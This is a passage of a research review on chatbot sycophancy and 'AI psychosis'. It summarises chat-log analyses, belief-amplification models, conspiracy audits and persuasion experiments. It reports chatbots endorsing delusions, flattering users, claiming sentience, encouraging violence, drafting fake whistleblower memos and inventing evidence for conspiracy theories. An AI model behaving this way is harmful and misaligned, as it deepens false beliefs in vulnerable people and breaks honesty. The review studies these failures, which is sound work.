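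In these American cases, no court has yet found that a chatbot caused or worsened a delusion. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and which court should hear them. Chail's is the only case discussed here in which a judge made findings after hearing psychiatrists questioned. The judge, Hilliard, concluded that the plan to kill predated both the psychosis and the chatbot.

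## What chatbots say to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs

Case reports show that chatbots have endorsed delusions, but not how often, because psychiatrists and journalists quote only a few striking replies from very long logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) classified all 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Most of the evidence on conspiracy theories comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots prepared questions and grade the answers.

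### Nineteen chat logs

Moore and colleagues recruited some of the 19 participants through a survey they ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Several had already spoken to the press, so the sample may overlap with cases reported in newspapers. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Their sample therefore provides examples of what chatbots wrote in conversations with signs of delusion, but it cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

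About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient. One participant fell in love with a character from a screenplay after the chatbot wrote love letters as that character. Another showed the chatbot articles that cast doubt on its sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the participant that they were in "danger" for discovering something that others had worked to suppress. The chatbot seems to have supplied much of this conspiracy theory.

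Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for messages, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. They could not read every message, so they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the labels. Gemini scored how well each label fit a message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A message received a label if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some labels, including those about harm.

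To check the results, human raters labelled 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority of raters 78% of the time. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, it scored 0.57. The raters' agreement with one another, on a similar measure, was 0.61. Most of Gemini's errors were in one direction. It missed only 8 of the 191 labels that most raters thought applied, but it applied 116 that they rejected. Some labels were much less reliable than others:

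| What the chatbot's message does | Average share of chatbot messages | Gemini's positive labels that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims abilities the chatbot lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
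| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for claimed sentience is fairly reliable, and 18 of the 19 participants received at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The figure for grand significance is probably much too high. The three raters could hardly agree on what counted, and there was no message that all three thought qualified.

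Moore and colleagues put overall sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in their introduction and more than 70% in their chart of the results. Both figures are poor measures of endorsement because they include messages that only restate what the user wrote, which a therapist might also do to acknowledge what someone has said. The best single figure for R1 is the 29.4% of chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.5% of the users' own messages. Chatbot replies are usually longer than the messages they answer and so have more room for a delusional sentence, which means this difference does not show that the chatbots were leading.

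All 19 participants sent at least one message that Gemini labelled as romantic, and 15 sent five or more, which is probably why the paper gives both figures for the number of users who expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

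Romantic messages were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after a message with a given label, compared with other messages at the same relative point. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

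The analysis did not adjust for differences between users, so it does not show that romance kept people talking. Romantic replies made up about a fifth of all chatbot messages but only 9% of the average participant's, so they were concentrated among the heaviest users. People who treat a chatbot as a partner may simply talk to it for longer. Users were also less likely than usual to endorse a delusion just after expressing romantic interest. The logs link romance to long conversations and claims of sentience, but give little direct support to R3, the premise that emotional support makes endorsement more frequent or more persuasive.

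The chatbots' replies to users in crisis were inconsistent. Two of the researchers confirmed by hand that 69 user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and that 82 expressed thoughts of violence against others. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which appears to be the discouragement figure used by mistake. These percentages are rough, because only two participants sent five or more of the messages about violence, and raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 chatbot messages that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence.

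Some individual replies were still alarming. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. This reply endorsed both the violence and the false belief behind it.

### The feedback-loop account

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that such conversations can develop through bidirectional belief amplification, their term for a process in which a person and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. They think this resembles what psychiatrists call *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

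Suppose a user writes that colleagues went to lunch without her and asks whether they are trying to exclude her. The chatbot's training favours agreement, so it treats her suspicion as reasonable. People tend to give more weight to information that fits what they already believe, so she takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. Her next message expresses more suspicion, and because the chatbot generates its next reply partly from that message, the reply does too.

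Dohnány and colleagues suggest that users who are attached to a chatbot will find it harder to doubt its replies. They acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited. In one study they cite, beliefs shifted most among people who saw the chatbot as intelligent, not among those who saw it as conscious.

Researchers simulated 300 conversations about a lunch to test whether a user and a chatbot can make each other more paranoid. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with different degrees of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking open questions. A third rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, after adjusting for how paranoid the replying side had been before. Each extra point in the user's message predicted a chatbot reply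 rated 0.45 points higher, and each extra point in the chatbot's message predicted a user reply rated 0.37 points higher.

Both sides of these conversations were language models, which tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence about the chatbot's half of the loop but, as Dohnány and colleagues accept, weak evidence about the human half.

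*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classic description, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a close companion who is not psychotic. A chatbot is not psychotic, so it cannot take the first person's role. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop can occur without the chatbot believing anything, as long as its replies become more delusional when the user's messages do and the user's messages then respond to those replies.

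A more serious challenge to the idea of a loop is that the influence may run only from the user to the chatbot. The delusion might develop on its own while the chatbot echoes it, much as earlier technologies are said to have shaped the content of delusions without causing them. If so, the chatbot's replies would not help predict the user's next message once the user's earlier messages are taken into account.

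### Testing the loop on real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on logs from 19 people, using the same labelling method as Moore and colleagues. They recorded only whether each of 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. They then estimated four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each one's earlier messages to their own later ones.

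For each pathway, the model keeps a running total of past influence. Mehta and colleagues call this total a latent state, because it has to be inferred from the messages. Every message that endorses a delusion adds one to the total, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the speaker on the receiving end takes a turn:

new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new endorsements)

The decay rate λ determines how quickly influence fades. It is easier to interpret as a half-life, the number of turns after which half the influence has gone. The totals then determine how likely the speaker's next message is to endorse a delusion:

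log-odds of endorsement = baseline + β₁ × total from the other speaker + β₂ × total from the speaker's own messages

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. Each coefficient β sets the strength of a pathway. The third column of figures in the table below comes from putting the average coefficients into these formulas.

| Pathway | Coefficient (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one endorsement on the odds at the next turn | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
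|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |

For a typical participant in a conversation with no delusional messages so far, the model estimates that one delusional message from the user raises the chance of the chatbot's next message endorsing a delusion from about 7% to about 21%. One delusional reply from the chatbot raises the equivalent chance for the user's next message from about 5% to about 8%. The coefficient for the user's influence on the chatbot is more than four times the coefficient for the chatbot's influence on the user, but the user's influence fades so fast that much of it is gone by the time the chatbot replies. By the third turn both effects are small, and the chatbot's is slightly larger.

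The model does not explain this difference, but a plausible reason is that a chatbot mainly answers the latest message, so the user's influence on it is strong and brief. If a user says he can see the future, the chatbot will reply about that, and if he then asks for a soup recipe, it will reply about soup. But a user who has just read that his discovery will change physics is likely to keep thinking about it and may bring it up again several messages later.

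The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, so a new endorsement often arrived before the effect of the last one had faded. As a result, the average accumulated influence was higher from chatbot to user than from user to chatbot, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap.

The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier endorsements had multiplied the odds of another by more than seven. Once this influence was high, it tended to stay high for about 17 chatbot messages, compared with about four for the user's influence on the chatbot. A chatbot's replies become part of the text it continues, so an early endorsement makes later ones more likely even if the user adds nothing new.

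This may be why ChatGPT kept reassuring Allan Brooks about his mathematics while Gemini, in a new conversation, did not. The finding also suggests that developers should test whether a model can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues propose doing this with real conversations like these.

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model that left out only the chatbot-to-user pathway. It fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with about 181,000 user messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the coefficient is more informative than the p-value. An increase from 5% to 8% is modest for one reply, but it could add up over the thousands these users received.

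### What the logs leave uncertain

The result means that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. Economists call this Granger causality, but it does not establish that one thing causes another. Suppose a manic user spends a night discussing a theory of time travel, and the chatbot endorses the theory five minutes before the user repeats it. The mania and the topic could explain both messages, and the model includes neither. Mehta and colleagues say that only an experiment could settle whether the chatbot's messages cause the user's, and that trying to induce delusions on this scale would be unethical.

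The labels might also make users' and chatbots' messages look more connected than they were. Gemini labelled each message using the three previous messages as context. If a user wrote only "yes, exactly" after a delusional reply, the label would depend on what the chatbot had just written. Mehta and colleagues did not account for labelling errors, and raters rejected the label on about a third of the user messages that Gemini had marked as delusional.

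The logs also contain no measure of conviction, so they cannot confirm R2, the premise that endorsement makes people more certain. Someone who mentions his discovery more often may be more certain of it, or he may just have found a chatbot that will keep discussing it. Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements. They treated a reply that challenged the delusion the same as a reply about an unrelated subject, so their analysis cannot show whether challenging a user helped.

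Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o, which produced 81% of the messages in the logs that recorded the model. GPT-5 produced about 12%. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content with GPT-5 too, but had too little data to compare the two models. The case for R1 is therefore strong but narrow. GPT-4o often endorsed delusions in long conversations with people who came to harm, but we can't infer from this how it treated its other users.

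### Answering a casually curious user

The people who donated logs were already deeply involved with a chatbot. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which someone hears about a conspiracy theory and asks a chatbot whether any of it is true. In November 2024, they put questions that a "casually curious" user might ask to seven chatbots: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and Grok-2 Mini in its normal and "Fun" modes. Companies have since replaced these models, so the results show how chatbots behaved two years ago.

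The questions covered nine theories. Five were old and thoroughly debunked, such as the claims that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and that aircraft spray harmful chemicals. The other four concerned recent news, including a claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as one asking why the CIA killed John F. Kennedy.

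Most answers described the theory and then countered it with facts. The chatbots countered the theory slightly more often after leading questions (78% of answers) than after neutral ones (73%), and they were slightly less likely to be non-committal. If sycophancy were the main influence, the leading questions should have drawn more agreement. The audit is therefore evidence against a broad version of R1, in which chatbots endorse whatever a user appears to believe.

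Grok's Fun Mode often treated a conspiracy theory and the established account as equally credible. When asked about 9/11, it listed websites that promote the inside-job theory, though it noted the criticisms of them. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on political topics. Perplexity was the most consistent at countering false claims and pointing to reliable sources.

Nearly all the chatbots were more permissive about the Kennedy assassination. They set out several theories, often took no position and encouraged the user to read further. FitzGerald and colleagues regard this as a failure, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. But they also accept that some questions about the assassination remain open, and a chatbot that takes no position on those questions has not endorsed a false belief. They applied a strict standard, criticising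 one ChatGPT answer for mentioning the CIA before Lee Harvey Oswald even though it went on to say there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement.

The chatbots were firmest against racist theories, such as the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies had added safeguards topic by topic, starting with the subjects most likely to embarrass them. If so, the safeguards would have been weaker for theories that were new or that a user had made up. This would usually include delusions, which tend to be about the person who holds them.

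### Twenty turns instead of one

FitzGerald and colleagues graded single answers, but they note that a committed believer would keep asking. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran longer conversations, mostly in October 2025. They took 14 opening messages, five of them about conspiracy theories, from SpiralBench, an existing test of whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. In one message, the user suggests that a research station in Alaska is causing earthquakes and freak weather. In another, the user asks what the censored pages in vaccine contracts are hiding. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers instructed it to be trusting and, in the conspiracy conversations, "easily seduced by conspiracies", but to let the chatbot lead.

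Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand to test the product people actually use. Two assistants graded every reply, scoring the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. Across all 14 conversations, GPT-4o averaged 3.57 points per reply for reinforcing delusions and GPT-5 averaged 1.06. GPT-5 also flattered the user about half as much as GPT-4o. But it didn't dispute false beliefs much more often, and it still scored higher for flattery (0.78) than for pushing back (0.44).

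GPT-4o did worse with conspiracy theories than with signs of mania or psychosis. In all five conspiracy conversations, its harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones, such as calming the user or suggesting outside help. In three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones. The difference may arise because OpenAI trained the model to notice symptoms such as not sleeping, which someone asking about vaccine contracts doesn't show. In the vaccine conversation, GPT-4o told the user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy". It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and then a fake company denial.

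Conversation length may explain much of the contrast with the earlier audit. The two models reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested seeking help most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. An audit that stopped after one answer would have missed this divergence. The studies also differ in their models, their questions and how gullible the user was, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length.

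These results are less precise than they look, because each version of each model had only 14 conversations and the two graders' scores for reinforcing delusions correlated at just 0.37. The simulated user was also told to be gullible, so real people may be harder to lead.

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the conversations through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers reach a model directly. Most researchers test chatbots this way because it is cheaper. GPT-4o scored 6.59 for reinforcing delusions through the API, nearly twice its score in ChatGPT, although OpenAI describes the two as essentially the same model. GPT-5's behaviour changed over time. When SpiralBench's developer tested it through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviours clearly outweighed harmful ones, although the model name was the same.

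## Whether agreement makes people more certain

Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to play the user, so their study shows what a chatbot will write but not whether a person would believe it. It therefore doesn't test R2, the premise that endorsement raises a person's conviction. The evidence on R2 comes from a mathematical model, which shows how agreement could make even a careful reasoner certain of something false, and from experiments that measured people's beliefs before and after they talked to a chatbot.

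### A perfectly rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built their model around a user who never reasons badly. She is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as she thinks each new piece of evidence warrants. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are safe in the model, but she doesn't know this and starts at 50%. She then talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

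1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of information about vaccines, such as a news report of a child's allergic reaction and a study of autism.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully.
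4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The number π is the sycophancy rate. The chatbot has no goal of its own in this model, and will confirm that vaccines are safe as readily as it will confirm that they are dangerous. In the simplest version, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the item if vaccines are dangerous ÷ probability of the item if they are safe)

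The odds are the user's probability that vaccines are dangerous divided by her probability that they are safe, so 50% confidence means odds of 1. Chandra and colleagues assumed that an item is worrying 3/5 of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 of the time if they are safe. Each worrying item therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each reassuring item divides them by 1.5. The two kinds cancel out, so only the surplus of one over the other matters. A surplus of one worrying item takes the user from 50% to 60%, four take her to 84%, and eight to 96%. It takes a surplus of twelve to pass 99%, which brings the odds to about 130, or 99.2%.

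Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user's confidence in the false hypothesis reaches 99% at any point. They chose this threshold to represent the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

An impartial chatbot rarely causes a catastrophic spiral. Vaccines are safe, so only 40% of the items it presents are worrying, and the reassuring items usually outnumber them by a growing margin. The chance that worrying items ever outnumber reassuring ones by 12 is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A chatbot that is always sycophantic (π = 1) confirms every opinion the user states, so she tends to keep moving in whichever direction she first leans. Half of the simulated conversations with this chatbot ended in a catastrophic spiral. The rate rose with π between these extremes, and it was significantly above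 the impartial baseline even when the chatbot was sycophantic only a tenth of the time.

The feedback is easiest to see when π = 0.5. If the user's current confidence that vaccines are dangerous is b, the chance that the next item is worrying is 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.4, which exceeds 50% once b is above 60%. If the conversation starts with two worrying items, her confidence rises to 69%, and from there she is more likely to move further from the truth than back towards it. To test how much this feedback matters, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up items at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

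### Truthful chatbots and warned users

To see what happens when a chatbot can't make things up, Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophantic one that reported only true items but could choose which to report. Suppose the user says she thinks vaccines are dangerous. In each round the chatbot has two true items, each with a 60% chance of being reassuring, so both are reassuring 36% of the time. In the other 64% of rounds, it has a true item that confirms her doubts and can report that one. An impartial chatbot would report a confirming item only 40% of the time.

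Truthfulness reduced the number of spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. The simulation may overstate how much truthfulness protects users, because a real chatbot can choose from far more than two facts. With five items per round, a chatbot could find a true one that confirmed the user's doubts 92% of the time.

The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues modelled an "informed" user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates that rate, π, from the conversation and discounts the replies to match. This helped far more than truthfulness did. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the chart of delusion rates for informed users has a scale that only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.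 The delusion rate was still significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell at higher values because constant agreement is easy to notice. The user then stopped trusting the chatbot and her confidence stayed near 50%, so she avoided the false belief but didn't learn the true one.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, spirals remained rare but were significantly more common than the baseline once π reached 0.2. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more than the one that made things up did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because users find it harder to detect bias in a selection of true facts.

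They conclude that warnings would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But most of those billion people never spend a hundred rounds asking a chatbot about a question they have no other information on. The simulation gives a better idea of how a spiral could happen than of how many people would experience one.

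A more serious doubt about warnings is that real users may not behave like Chandra and colleagues' informed user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, and both kept believing it. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found agreement in 86% of the exchanges he analysed from Brooks's log and flattery in 91%. The informed user would probably have noticed agreement on that scale and discounted it. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who detected flattery became more sceptical, while others considered it valid or even welcome.

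Warnings might protect users without protecting the people they talk to. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated an earlier simulation and added a listener who talks to the user afterwards. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, naive users became deluded about 45% of the time and informed users almost never did. But the informed users distorted the listener's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as the naive users did.

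This result is less alarming than it sounds. Konigsberg measures distortion as the gap between the listener's final belief and what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who finishes the conversation undecided has less truth to pass on, and that loss counts as distortion. The listener also treats each of the user's remarks as a separate observation of the world, although they all reflect one person's opinion.

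### What the model assumes

The model assumes every item is new and independent evidence, but in a real conversation a chatbot may restate one claim in a dozen ways. If all twelve worrying items came from the same flawed study, a careful reader would count them as one and her confidence would rise from 50% to 60%, while a less careful reader might count all twelve and reach 99%.

The model also assumes that the user has no sources other than the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), which extends the model to networks of people, notes that earlier models of these spirals all left out other influences. If half the items a naive user hears come from impartial sources, a chatbot with a sycophancy rate of π = 0.8 affects her beliefs as if the rate were 0.4. The model is therefore most realistic for isolated users. In some case reports, such as those of Torres and the Danish student, ChatGPT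 encouraged that isolation.

The user's initial confidence also matters. Very few people think there is a 50% chance that they have discovered a new kind of mathematics. A user who started at 1% would need a surplus of 23 confirming items to reach 99%, rather than the 12 needed from 50%. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that stronger initial confidence in the truth lowers the rate of spirals, but they found that it did not change the pattern across values of π.

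The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% for real models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that in the same tests, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The higher estimate includes cases where the model gave way to a user who was right. Real chatbots may also become more sycophantic during a conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot agrees more when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

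In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot's agreement can make an ideal reasoner certain without any irrationality or emotional bond. This does not establish that ordinary people are vulnerable too. Chandra and colleagues argue that it does, because an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist. But a stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot writes is immune to it, despite reasoning worse than the ideal reasoner. Experiments are needed to test whether agreement has this effect on real people.

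### Guessing a rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule that produced them. Most guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and test it with examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. These examples seem to confirm the guess, but they also fit the true rule, which in this version was that all three numbers are even.

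Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if a chatbot takes its examples from the user's guess rather than from the true rule, users on average learn nothing about which hypothesis is right. But a user who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess will become more confident in it, even if she is unbiased, as long as she mistakenly assumes the examples are a fair sample.

They recruited 557 people, who each played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. After each set of numbers, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The examples always fit the true rule, but the chatbot chose them differently for different groups:

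| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instruction on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used it were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random examples, but they became slightly more confident. Batista and Griffiths told another chatbot to validate people enthusiastically but did not tell it how to choose examples. Of the participants who used that chatbot, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not hurt performance more than the default chatbot did.

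The large gap in confidence comes mostly from the people who became less sure. Agreeable examples raised confidence by only 5.4 points, whereas random examples lowered it by more than half the scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreeable examples deprive people of reasons for doubt than that they make people much more certain. The figure for random examples may be somewhat off, because 16.1% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

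It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. When someone states a rule in a guessing game, a chatbot might offer an example that fits because it takes the statement as a request to check the rule. Batista and Griffiths list this as one possible explanation, along with training that rewards agreement. Both would affect the user in the same way, but a developer would need to fix them differently.

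### Political opinions, quarrels and decisions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied politics, where people often have a personal stake, unlike in a rule about even numbers. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control and questioned another's. A third group discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

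People who talked to the sycophantic chatbots became more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while those who talked to the disagreeable chatbots became less extreme and less certain. Participants considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased, and they preferred the sycophantic ones and chose to use them. Someone who wanted a neutral opinion might therefore pick a sycophantic chatbot, even though it is the least likely to provide one.

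The third experiment separated facts from validation, which usually occur together. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others validated or disagreed with it without giving facts. The change in extremity and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports R2 but suggests that an endorsement persuades because of the reasons that come with it. It also fits the model, in which the user responds only to evidence.

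Standard chatbots had less influence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Rathje and colleagues found they had no effect on political attitudes. A stronger political attitude is also not necessarily a false belief. The experiments show that a chatbot instructed to take people's side can make them more certain, but not that chatbots usually have this effect or that they lead people to false beliefs.

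*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar pattern. In it, 200 people discussed three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The two sycophantic versions did not change people's opinions significantly more often than the default one. But people were more likely to lose confidence after talking to a version that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and they found it less respectful and less satisfying. The default version was already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard test, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic. The study had only about 50 people per version and no group without a chatbot, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of ordinary sycophancy.

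Personal disputes are closer to what people discuss with companions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, the comparison chatbot was designed not to be sycophantic, so some of the difference may come from it making people less sure of themselves.

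Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence against R2 as a general claim about sycophantic chatbots. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided, either with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They would have moved further apart if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they were leaning.

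Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite, that the chatbot would drive people apart. To explain the result, Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as Chandra and colleagues' informed user does, so they can still learn from the facts and counterarguments in a biased reply. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual weakened the effect, but choices still did not move further apart than they did without a chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery.

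However, people in this experiment were more confident that they had made the best decision after talking to the chatbot. Some of that confidence was justified, because their choices also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The result does not directly contradict R2, since a person can move towards the middle and still feel surer. But it does show that sycophantic replies need not entrench people's first impressions, at least if the replies also contain some opposing arguments. The delusional replies in the chat logs often contained none. A person deciding how to invest is also used to weighing reasons on both sides, whereas someone who thinks he has been chosen for a mission may not be looking for reasons to doubt it.

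### Chatbots instructed to promote conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. They kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false. Participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation took between five and ten minutes.

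In the first study, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed the safeguards. The second study used ordinary GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to make up evidence. The third study told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, which again allowed invented evidence, participants talked to one of four newer models. The table shows the average change in belief for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories:

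| Study and model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
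| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two studies, the chatbots raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as they lowered it when arguing against one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Arguments against the theory had an advantage only in producing large changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

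The newer models changed people's beliefs more, perhaps because they wrote about twice as much. Inventing more evidence does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less.

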